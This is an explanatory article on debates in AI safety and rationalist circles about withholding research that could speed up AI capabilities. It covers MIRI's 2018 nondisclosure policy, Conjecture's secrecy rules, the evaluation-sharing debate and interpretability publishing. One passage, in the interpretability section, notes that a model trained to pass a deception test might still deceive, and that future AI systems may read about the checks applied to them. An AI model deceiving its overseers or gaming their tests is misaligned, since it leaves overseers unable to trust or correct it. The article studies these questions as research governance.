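# Arguments in the AI safety and rationalist communities for withholding capabilities-relevant research

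## Why might publishing AI safety research do harm?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers believe they should keep some of their findings private, because these could help others build more powerful and more dangerous systems. This view is found mainly in the AI safety field and the rationalist community, the writers and researchers around the web forum LessWrong. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, made it a formal policy.

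*Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power or data. *Alignment research* tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Timelines* are estimates of how long AI will take to match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, and anything that speeds this up "shortens" them. Many people in the debate fear a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction, if AI reaches that level before alignment research has succeeded. A *capabilities externality* is an unintended gain in capabilities from work done for another purpose, such as safety.

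The general concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. People in AI safety usually shorten this to "infohazard". The definition covers information that harms the person who learns it, such as the ending of a film or a secret that makes its holder a target. It also covers information that someone could use to harm others, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The dispute over AI research is about this second kind, because someone who reads a paper on training methods may use it to build something dangerous.

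Even a paper without detailed instructions can do harm. Bostrom pointed out that a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that drawing attention to an already published idea can also add to the risk. But he also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His typology does not settle how these harms compare with the benefits of open information, which is the central question in the AI debate.

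### The argument and a worked example

Advocates of withholding argue that insights from safety work can also improve capabilities. Someone who finds out why a model fails may be able to make it fail less often, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. The most disputed example is interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Advocates also argue that more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and that capabilities researchers can use a new insight sooner because they have the chips and a product to improve. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. If capabilities advance faster, alignment researchers have less time. Advocates conclude that publishing at least some insights does more harm than good, and that whoever has them should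 keep them private.

Publishing safety research that speeds up dangerous AI may still do more good than harm if it speeds up alignment work more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI will arrive in 120 months and alignment researchers will finish their work in 118. A safety team then writes a paper that would bring dangerous AI forward by six months and save alignment researchers nine. If the team publishes, the AI arrives in month 114 and the alignment work ends in month 109. The margin grows from two months to five, so publication looks right even though it brings dangerous AI sooner.

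If a company would have found the capabilities half of the result a month later anyway, publication shortens the available time by only one month instead of six, and the margin grows to ten months. But if publication still shortens it by six months, and alignment researchers would soon have found their half unaided, the paper might save them only a month. They would then finish in month 117, three months too late.

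The order of the work matters as much, because some alignment problems may form a chain in which each step has to wait for the one before, and extra people cannot speed it up. If the nine months the paper saves all come off side tasks, the chain still ends in month 118, while dangerous AI now arrives in month 114. Some researchers therefore reject the common defence that a project "helps alignment more than it helps capabilities", since the months saved may not make up for the months lost.

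The team could also show the paper only to alignment researchers. If nothing leaks, they gain nine months without losing any, and the margin is eleven months. Withholding the paper from the public can therefore look attractive even when open publication would do net good, but it excludes outside readers who might have found a mistake or built on the result.

### How much a single idea can matter

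All this assumes that ideas drive AI progress. If progress came only from buying more chips, a leaked insight would change little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) includes a comparison that suggests ideas do matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the true number would have to be about 11 times higher to match Llama's.

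*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated how much computing the experiments in each innovation's original paper used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more hardware than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that large AI companies buy by the thousand. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, worked on one machine with eight older chips.

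A small group can evidently produce an idea that matters, and many safety teams are small groups. But Barnett's figures underestimate the computation developers used, because they leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests at scale. They also cover no closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about two and a half times a year. If the trends hold, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to around a thousand H100s.

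Researchers can have a good idea without knowing that it is good. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

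They found the missing gains when they varied the scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the amount of compute used for training in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers alone improved efficiency by a factor of about 350. That switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is extrapolated a long way, from models with under 30 million parameters, and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend.

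Most ideas improve capabilities very little, so publishing most withheld papers would hardly have sped up AI development. A few ideas help enormously, but Gundlach and colleagues note that these may look modest in small experiments. A safety team that sees a slight gain on a small model therefore can't conclude that its idea is safe to publish. Its rivals face the same difficulty, though, because someone has to pay for a large experiment to find out how much the idea helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another possible explanation, that developers found ideas that help at large scale because they were scaling up at the time, in which case researchers with fewer chips might have found other ideas.

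### The dispute over measuring capabilities

In 2023 the trade-off became a practical question for people who test language models. Publishing a careful measurement of what a model can do may alert governments and developers to a danger, but it may also attract investors and show engineers what to fix.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, argued that its evaluations team should share more information. The team, ARC Evals, tested models for dangerous abilities. Christiano favored sharing more of its test results and tasks, and even small improvements in the design of agents (language models set up to carry out tasks in many steps) when these were hard to separate from the results. He wrote that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond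 to demonstrated capabilities more than to anything else. He also argued that the people pushing hardest for progress already know their models well, so the information mostly reaches outsiders.

Christiano also thought that acceleration would lose less time than it seems to. Speeding up agents by a day now uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise make later, so later progress slows by perhaps half a day. Christiano valued a day later on, when systems are powerful and many more people are working on the risks, at about two days now, which makes the loss and the gain cancel out. Overall, Christiano put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, and called this "a wild guess". The post has firmer evidence that other people would rediscover a withheld idea. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, several people had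 independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so little would have changed if one of them had kept quiet.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed in the comments on Christiano's post that sharing such information was probably good overall, but he did not agree that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that humans can follow, while Habryka expected companies to train them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. By 2025, Barnett observed that developers were putting increasingly more computing power into reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is closer to Habryka's forecast. Another commenter thought the first question was what people would have tried anyway.

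A few weeks later Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, surveyed people in the field on a similar question. Cotra wanted to fund research on what language models can do in the real world, and expected the work to shorten timelines but believed that the benefits were larger. Cotra worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides, and a well-meaning group ends up taking steps that most of its members think are harmful. Cotra sent the survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and 30 replied (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 2023).

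| Would the funding be positive or negative overall? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Eleven of the 30 respondents said that their first instinct was to feel torn. Cotra chose the recipients and told them in the email that she favoured the project, so the result may somewhat overstate support for it. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the 25 in favour would still have been a majority of the 47 recipients. The respondents endorsed measurement, which is much narrower than publishing whatever a safety team discovers.

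Nate Soares of MIRI answered "No idea", more because he doubted the benefits than because he worried about acceleration. He thought evaluations might give a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred work on hard limits on capabilities. Habryka leaned positive about small projects. He thought adapting existing models for less than about a million dollars was probably fine, but that a five-million-dollar run to train frontier models on many game environments would be bad.

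Cotra (2023) launched funding for benchmarks that November in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* that developers have since used several of the resulting benchmarks to test frontier models before release. This is some of the benefit Cotra hoped for, but nobody has a comparable measure of any harm from publishing the benchmarks.

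### Soares's request and the replies

Soares (2023) had made a broader appeal earlier that year. *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* called pushing the frontier of the current kind of AI "highly anti-social" and asked everyone who did so directly, for its own sake, to stop until researchers understood what they were building. As an alternative, Soares suggested studying how modern AI works, preferably in a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use their insights to advance capabilities. This is a form of withholding in which insights stay within a group instead of a single team.

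A commenter asked how Soares's request applied to safety work with side effects. For example, ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 as an agent, and a published account of the tests may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, an early program that let the model pursue goals on its own. Others were already building similar tools, so the commenter guessed that the account made a difference of a few weeks at most. Soares answered that the request was not aimed at alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a regretted side effect, although some of them made trade-offs that Soares would not make.

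One critic argued that this exception made the request meaningless, because nearly anyone who read it would claim to qualify. Others objected that the goal should be to advance alignment faster than capabilities, not to delay AI, or that China would carry on regardless. *Devil's Advocate* (2023) raised the concern that if conscientious people leave a field when asked, the field may slow down, but the people who remain will be less conscientious on average. The same applies to secrecy, because only people who care about the harm would follow a norm of silence.

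### When AI systems do the research

How long a withheld idea stays undiscovered depends on how fast others can search, and AI systems now do part of the searching. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test planned each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. They compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

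One might infer that secrets will therefore keep for less time, though this is not a finding of the study. Suppose rivals would need 24 months of experiments to rediscover an idea. If experiments were the only bottleneck, a factor of 2.3 would cut the wait to about ten months, and one more doubling would cut it to about five.

The inference is strongest for ideas that answer a question people are already asking. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models, and picked ones whose answers are quick to check. The models' final scores, as opposed to their speed, have improved steadily with no recent acceleration. Choosing the problem is harder for them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models propose research based on the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell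 far behind on concrete approaches. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment of four frontier companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas. An unexpected idea may therefore stay hidden for years, compared with only months for the next obvious step on a known problem.

Faster research also increases the harm that publishing can do. A company whose AI systems can test an idea within days will apply a published insight sooner, and alignment researchers can keep pace only if they have similar systems and the chips to run them.

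## What did MIRI's policy of not disclosing research involve, and what came of it?

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and that MIRI would usually release one only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers normally post their papers openly online. The news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme response it had yet seen to worries about openness.

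The rule mainly concerned a research programme that MIRI began in 2017. Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps meant to reduce its errors. The finished network works, but people find it very hard to tell how. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization (roughly, the search for good solutions) that people could understand and steer from the start. It wanted something as widely applicable as gradient descent, but did not expect it to be faster or cheaper than existing methods. MIRI also studied which parts of thinking a machine could carry out transparently, and ran software experiments on specific alignment problems.

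MIRI called the purpose of this work *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer, but a student today can learn concepts that resolve the question. Soares thought that people who discussed "optimization" or "aiming" an AI system, himself included, were still as confused as those mathematicians.

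### Why MIRI closed its research

Most of the reasons Soares gave would hold even if the findings were harmless. He argued that MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take researchers' time away from developing new ones. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations instead of reading the notebooks. MIRI had already published logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and engineers had found no use for it.

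Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment insight might also help capabilities, and many shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. The new rule let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and let MIRI assess the danger later, before telling anyone else. The evidence for this benefit is self-reports from researchers, including Soares, who did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings.

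MIRI's remaining reason for withholding research was that the information itself could be hazardous. Soares argued that nobody can tell in advance what a deep insight will lead to.

Interval arithmetic is the harmless case. Computers usually store a number as one rounded value, and the rounding errors can build up unnoticed. In interval arithmetic, the program keeps a lower and an upper bound instead. Given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it reports a square root between 1.97 and 2.03, so the user knows how large the error can be. This is a real insight about arithmetic, but it does not speed up any calculation and would not help anyone train a bigger model. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were of this kind, it should spread them as widely as possible.

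The people who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability theory, even though the theory alone can't sort pictures of cats and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about it. Soares worried that a successful theory of how to build steerable optimizers might similarly help capabilities research five or ten years later, in a way nobody foresaw. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

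The worry that MIRI's ideas might be dangerous is weaker if timelines are short. If deep learning was already close to human-level AI in 2018, a new theory would not have had time to influence capabilities research before such AI arrived. Soares did not want to rely on that, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and the policy had to be safe if AI took longer. The argument from haste, by contrast, gets stronger the sooner one expects AI. MIRI therefore had a reason to withhold its research whether timelines were short or long, but the possible danger of its ideas was the main reason only with longer timelines.

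### The costs and the failed project

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it could try out fewer collaborations. It would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and they would miss out on its insights. Donors would have less work to judge it by, and keeping secrets would be a social and administrative burden. MIRI planned to make up for some of the losses in hiring, and Soares was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, but he thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, but by 2018 it was less short of money and saw outreach as a job for others.

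LessWrong readers discussed the announcement in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). A student planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency feared rediscovering insights MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be beneficial. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who would make the breakthroughs might not be researchers yet, and that they would learn the field by reading MIRI's work. Hobson suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Ben Pace called the policy a very bad strategy for building a research field, but a sensible one for an organisation that cared only about making progress itself.

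In a December 2020 update (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work.

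MIRI kept most of its other research private by default but published some, such as Scott Garrabrant's write-up of Cartesian frames, a new mathematical way to describe an agent and its surroundings. MIRI warned readers that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

The failure is weak evidence for or against secrecy, because ambitious research often fails in the open too, and nobody ran the same project publicly for comparison. If the theory was flawed, an outside critic might have spotted the flaw in the first year, but outside readers would have made little difference if the problem was simply too hard. Soares did not know which it was, and without the technical details, outsiders cannot work it out or tell whether the ideas were ever dangerous. An optimization method that does not work is unlikely to speed up anyone's AI, so the rule may have protected very little,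 but MIRI had to decide before it knew the method would fail. Without those details, someone who has the same idea today may spend years repeating the failure.

The same problem came up in the comments on MIRI's fundraising post (2025), where a reader complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and asked it to say at least how many hours had gone into the dangerous projects and whether they were still active. MIRI could presumably answer that without revealing any ideas. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI published no full list of outputs and spending because it wanted to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. Sabien also called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced "(essentially) nothing". Those dates do not quite match the project that Soares gave up on in 2020,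 so Sabien may have meant a later phase or a different effort.

### Secrecy between colleagues

The 2018 announcement covered what MIRI told outsiders, but Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) described secrecy among its own staff. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops with MIRI.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, leaving after the new programme began but before MIRI announced the policy.

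According to Taylor, many researchers were working on secret projects, and MIRI told staff not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone might have to admit to having a secret project. Staff were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, but people discouraged this, arguing that a serious conversation about timelines among rationalists would make AI come sooner. Taylor later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous the forecasts were.

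Commenters disagreed about the ban on asking. One thought it made no sense to keep secrets from colleagues who understood the danger, because they had to talk freely to get ahead of the rest of the world. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies give even trusted staff only the information they need, because anyone may slip up. A third suggested that a group has to set up such rules early, because it may be too late by the time the group knows it has a dangerous secret.

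The need-to-know argument is a good one for an organisation with something dangerous to hide. But it conflicts with Soares's claim that closed research lets people share unchecked ideas with colleagues. If MIRI kept the ban after 2018, it gave up part of that benefit. The advice about the blog post is harder to defend, because a forecast contains no method anyone could use. It could do harm only by drawing attention to AI, which was already getting plenty by 2017.

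### Conjecture's alternative

In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment start-up, published a much more detailed set of rules. They covered only information that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI, not information that was merely embarrassing (Conjecture 2022). This included new techniques for training networks faster. It also included Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, a technique that others had already published, because revealing that might draw attention to the technique.

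Each project was secret, private or public. Only people named on a written access list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss private projects with members of specified groups, such as another alignment organisation, and public projects with anyone. A coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, had access to every secret and private project and settled doubtful cases. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal.

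At Conjecture, releasing something took more agreement than hiding it. A secret project became private only if the coordinator and everyone on the project agreed. To make a private project public, all its members had to agree and then persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders, and suggested Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano among others. The public would still not know what Conjecture was hiding, but someone without a stake in the company would see a result before its release. The outsiders had no role in decisions to keep something secret, so they could not correct excessive caution. MIRI's 2018 announcement did not mention any such outside check.

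Conjecture justified the access lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. The table also shows the results for a project with five people on its list.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
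|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's. Conjecture did not state this assumption, and it is probably not quite true. Colleagues share the same training and habits, and if careful people tend to work with other careful people, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than in the table. Time lowers that chance, since, as Conjecture noted, a secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a month. A leak does harm only if it reaches someone able to use it. The difference between the columns matters more than the exact figures, and it is a good reason to keep access lists short.

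The policy was also hard on employees. Most of Conjecture's employees socialised mainly with colleagues and talked mostly about work, and the company recognised that someone who felt isolated by a secret was more likely to reveal it. It considered adding a trusted friend to a project's list, who would know the outline but not the details. That would help the employee, but one more person would know about the project.

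### From a private rule to a proposed law

MIRI (2023) announced new leadership and said that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Early in 2024 it said policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders had expected.

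MIRI does not seem to have formally ended the 2018 rule. Sabien wrote in December 2025 that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago", but did not say whether the policy still applied. MIRI now publishes a good deal. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reported six new papers by its governance team, all open to the public. But the rule always allowed MIRI to choose to release work, so these papers do not show that the rule has lapsed.

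MIRI now wants governments to restrict the kind of research it once declined to publish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than many near-frontier models of the time had used, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

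They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing would not last without it. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could match a run at the upper limit with 1/243 of the computing, an amount that would not need approval. A single discovery could also undermine the limit with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 350, which would make such a leap far more dangerous.

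The draft would restrict research on substantially better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop anyone from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. They would set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which alignment researchers might well need.

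In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms that might help show whether a country was complying. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, and five at the use of known chips, while the other three are meant to stop dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. The 28 include rewards for whistleblowers, polygraphs and sting operations. Under another, inspectors would review high-risk organisations' results before publication to check that they contain no banned research, and automated classifiers could speed this up. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find covert projects, and that secret data centres would be the hardest problem.

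The 2018 rule let MIRI pursue any idea as long as it kept the work private, whereas the draft would make prohibited research illegal even if nobody published it. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent might have been prohibited, since the draft allows restrictions on new approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

A law would also apply to people who see no danger. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Researchers would have to show controlled work to inspectors, so someone outside the organisation could check it, which nobody outside MIRI could do with its research.

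But a legislator has to define the forbidden ideas in advance, and a mistake affects everyone, whereas an organisation can withhold a paper on a hunch and change its mind a month later. Scher leaves open which research to ban, and warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

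## Should interpretability research be published?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs from its internal parts. If they succeed, developers might be able to check whether a model is deceiving them, but they might also learn how to build a more powerful one. MIRI had kept most of its work private since 2018, while most interpretability researchers published theirs. In 2023 people in the field argued about whether interpretability researchers should keep publishing.

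In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares wrote that he still supported interpretability research but did not think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. He guessed the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. He also thought the field's growth was important and that secrecy would hinder it. But he predicted that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter, researchers would stumble on serious capability gains before their work could save anyone, and that they would have to start working privately before then.

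Soares accepted that publishing could in principle shorten timelines and still improve the odds of success, but he suspected that this did not happen in practice. He thought secrecy mattered much more for direct capabilities research, and told anyone campaigning for it to start there. For interpretability, he favoured the kind of network described in his request to stop advancing capabilities, with members sharing findings freely inside it. He left the decision to the researchers. He wrote that his main aim was to keep it acceptable to say that there was a trade-off.

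His timing would be hard to follow in practice. Researchers would have to recognise the first dangerous insight before publishing it, and an idea that helps enormously at scale may look modest in a small experiment. The network would also have to exist by then.

One commenter thought that Soares underestimated the downsides of secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a set of insights, when it also produces tools. Tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with PyTorch, a popular open-source library for building neural networks. A closed network of researchers can share insights, but it has too few users to improve tools this way. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so.

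### Differential publishing

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan tried to identify which results were safe to release. They began with the case for publishing. Alignment is probably hard, so many people will have to build on each other's work, and newcomers cannot build on documents that circulate only among insiders. Publications help researchers get jobs and grants, and attract academics who had not heard of the field. Researchers check their results more carefully when they know others will read them.

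Hobbhahn and Chan described several ways interpretability research could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case of this happening. A finding might give capabilities researchers an idea, and Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers where it had. Good tools might let engineers see quickly whether a model had learned a concept, and so improve the model in fewer attempts.

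Publishing a test for deception carries a separate risk. Developers may train their models until the models pass it, and a model might then pass while still deceiving people in some way nobody thought to test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted the field to keep some of its tests in reserve. They also pointed out that future AI systems may read about the methods people use to check them. They considered both risks much less important than the effect on capabilities.

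Some AI safety researchers have suspected that the more useful interpretability becomes for alignment, the more useful it becomes for capabilities. Their example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Someone who fully understood this could read much more of what a language model computes, but might also find a model design that needs a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, the lack of capability gains so far is not very reassuring, because interpretability may still be too weak to help with either alignment or capabilities.

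A few findings matter far more than the rest, so a small number of publishing decisions will account for most of the good and harm. A researcher who has published five minor papers without bad effects has learned almost nothing about what a major one would do.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended *differential publishing*, which means choosing how widely to share each result based on how much it helps alignment and how much it helps capabilities. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted people, post it on LessWrong or the more specialised Alignment Forum, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference. Each step reaches more people, and a smaller share of them care about alignment. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small group of specialists, whom a researcher can reach through the narrower channels. Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default,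 since researchers cannot take back what they post online. Conjecture had a coordinator to settle doubtful cases, but under their proposal the author decides, and asks someone more senior if in doubt.

Deciding case by case which interpretability results to publish works only if researchers can tell which ones help capabilities more relative to alignment. If every result helped capabilities exactly half as much as it helped alignment, the field might as well publish everything or nothing. Hobbhahn and Chan believed that this ratio varies. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train networks. They saw less risk in probes, which detect whether a network represents some piece of information, and very little in finding another example of a known kind of mechanism.

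Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, gave another reason to think that it varies. Many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and Casper thought it might be especially important to publish those. A more pessimistic commenter pointed out that quantum mechanics does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs, and expected that people would often learn only years after publication whether an insight favoured safety or capabilities.

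### What other researchers thought

Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from the field. One contributor, listed only as Richard, thought it "straightforwardly good" to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. Richard suspected the objections came more from a moral rule against contributing to capabilities than from an estimate of the consequences, and thought the field had much bigger things to worry about.

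Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed both secrecy and worrying about every indirect effect to the point of paralysis. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and accepted that some of them would be excited about capabilities. Nanda still thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without teaching anyone how models work. But Nanda thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, because a researcher whose results would be harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. Nanda told newcomers not to worry, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a capabilities breakthrough.

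Lucius Bushnaq thought that interpretability had not improved capabilities because it was still "really bad". Bushnaq guessed that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write ordinary code by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Anyone who could do that would probably also know how to build much better models. Bushnaq therefore wanted researchers to set up trusted channels early, with non-disclosure agreements possibly based only on honour, because building them near the end would take time the field could not spare. Soares repeated his proposal for a large community closed to outsiders.

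Nanda and Bushnaq both thought that interpretability had achieved little so far and that real understanding would help alignment as well as capabilities. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Nanda feared that secrecy would keep the field too small to succeed, but Bushnaq worried that the field would succeed before it was ready. If researchers used trusted channels only for rare, foundational results, the field could prepare as Bushnaq suggested and still publish most of its work, as Nanda wanted.

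In the comments, both sides cited the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Supporters of secrecy inferred that most readers of a paper would use it for capabilities. One commenter concluded instead that publishing is very good for interpretability's progress relative to capabilities. If interpretability researchers produced a hypothetical 100 useful results a year and capabilities researchers 10,000, one more result would add 1% to the first field and 0.01% to the second, even if it were equally useful to both. The argument fails for rare results that are each worth hundreds of ordinary ones to capabilities researchers, which are the results Soares and Bushnaq worried about.

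Another commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne, argued that academics will publish something in any case. Those who switch from capabilities to interpretability may choose topics that help both, but the commenter considered this better than their previous work. James Payor disagreed with courting such people, expecting them to give the most prestige to whatever sped up their own work, and preferred that researchers share insights only with groups they trust.

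A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the past might be a poor guide because capabilities researchers may start looking to interpretability for ideas. Most advances in machine learning had come from changing a design and seeing whether it worked better, the commenter wrote, but each attempt costs more as models grow.

### Induction heads and the H3 paper

The two capabilities papers that Hobbhahn and Chan knew of both drew on research into induction heads. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In most models, each attention layer has several *heads* that work in parallel, comparing each token with earlier ones and copying information from them. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) gives the example of a text that contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An earlier head records at each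 token which one came before it, so the induction head can find the token that followed "Harry" last time and make "Potter" the likely next word.

Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads may explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it without further training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Anthropic, an AI company, did the research partly for safety reasons, because in-context learning makes it harder to foresee what a model will do after a long text.

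A group based mainly at Stanford used the finding to look for a replacement for attention that needs less computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, *n*². The computation for their design, H3, grows as *n* log *n*. If a text becomes 64 times as long, growing from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, *n*² increases by a factor of 4,096, while *n* log *n* increases by a factor of only about 102.

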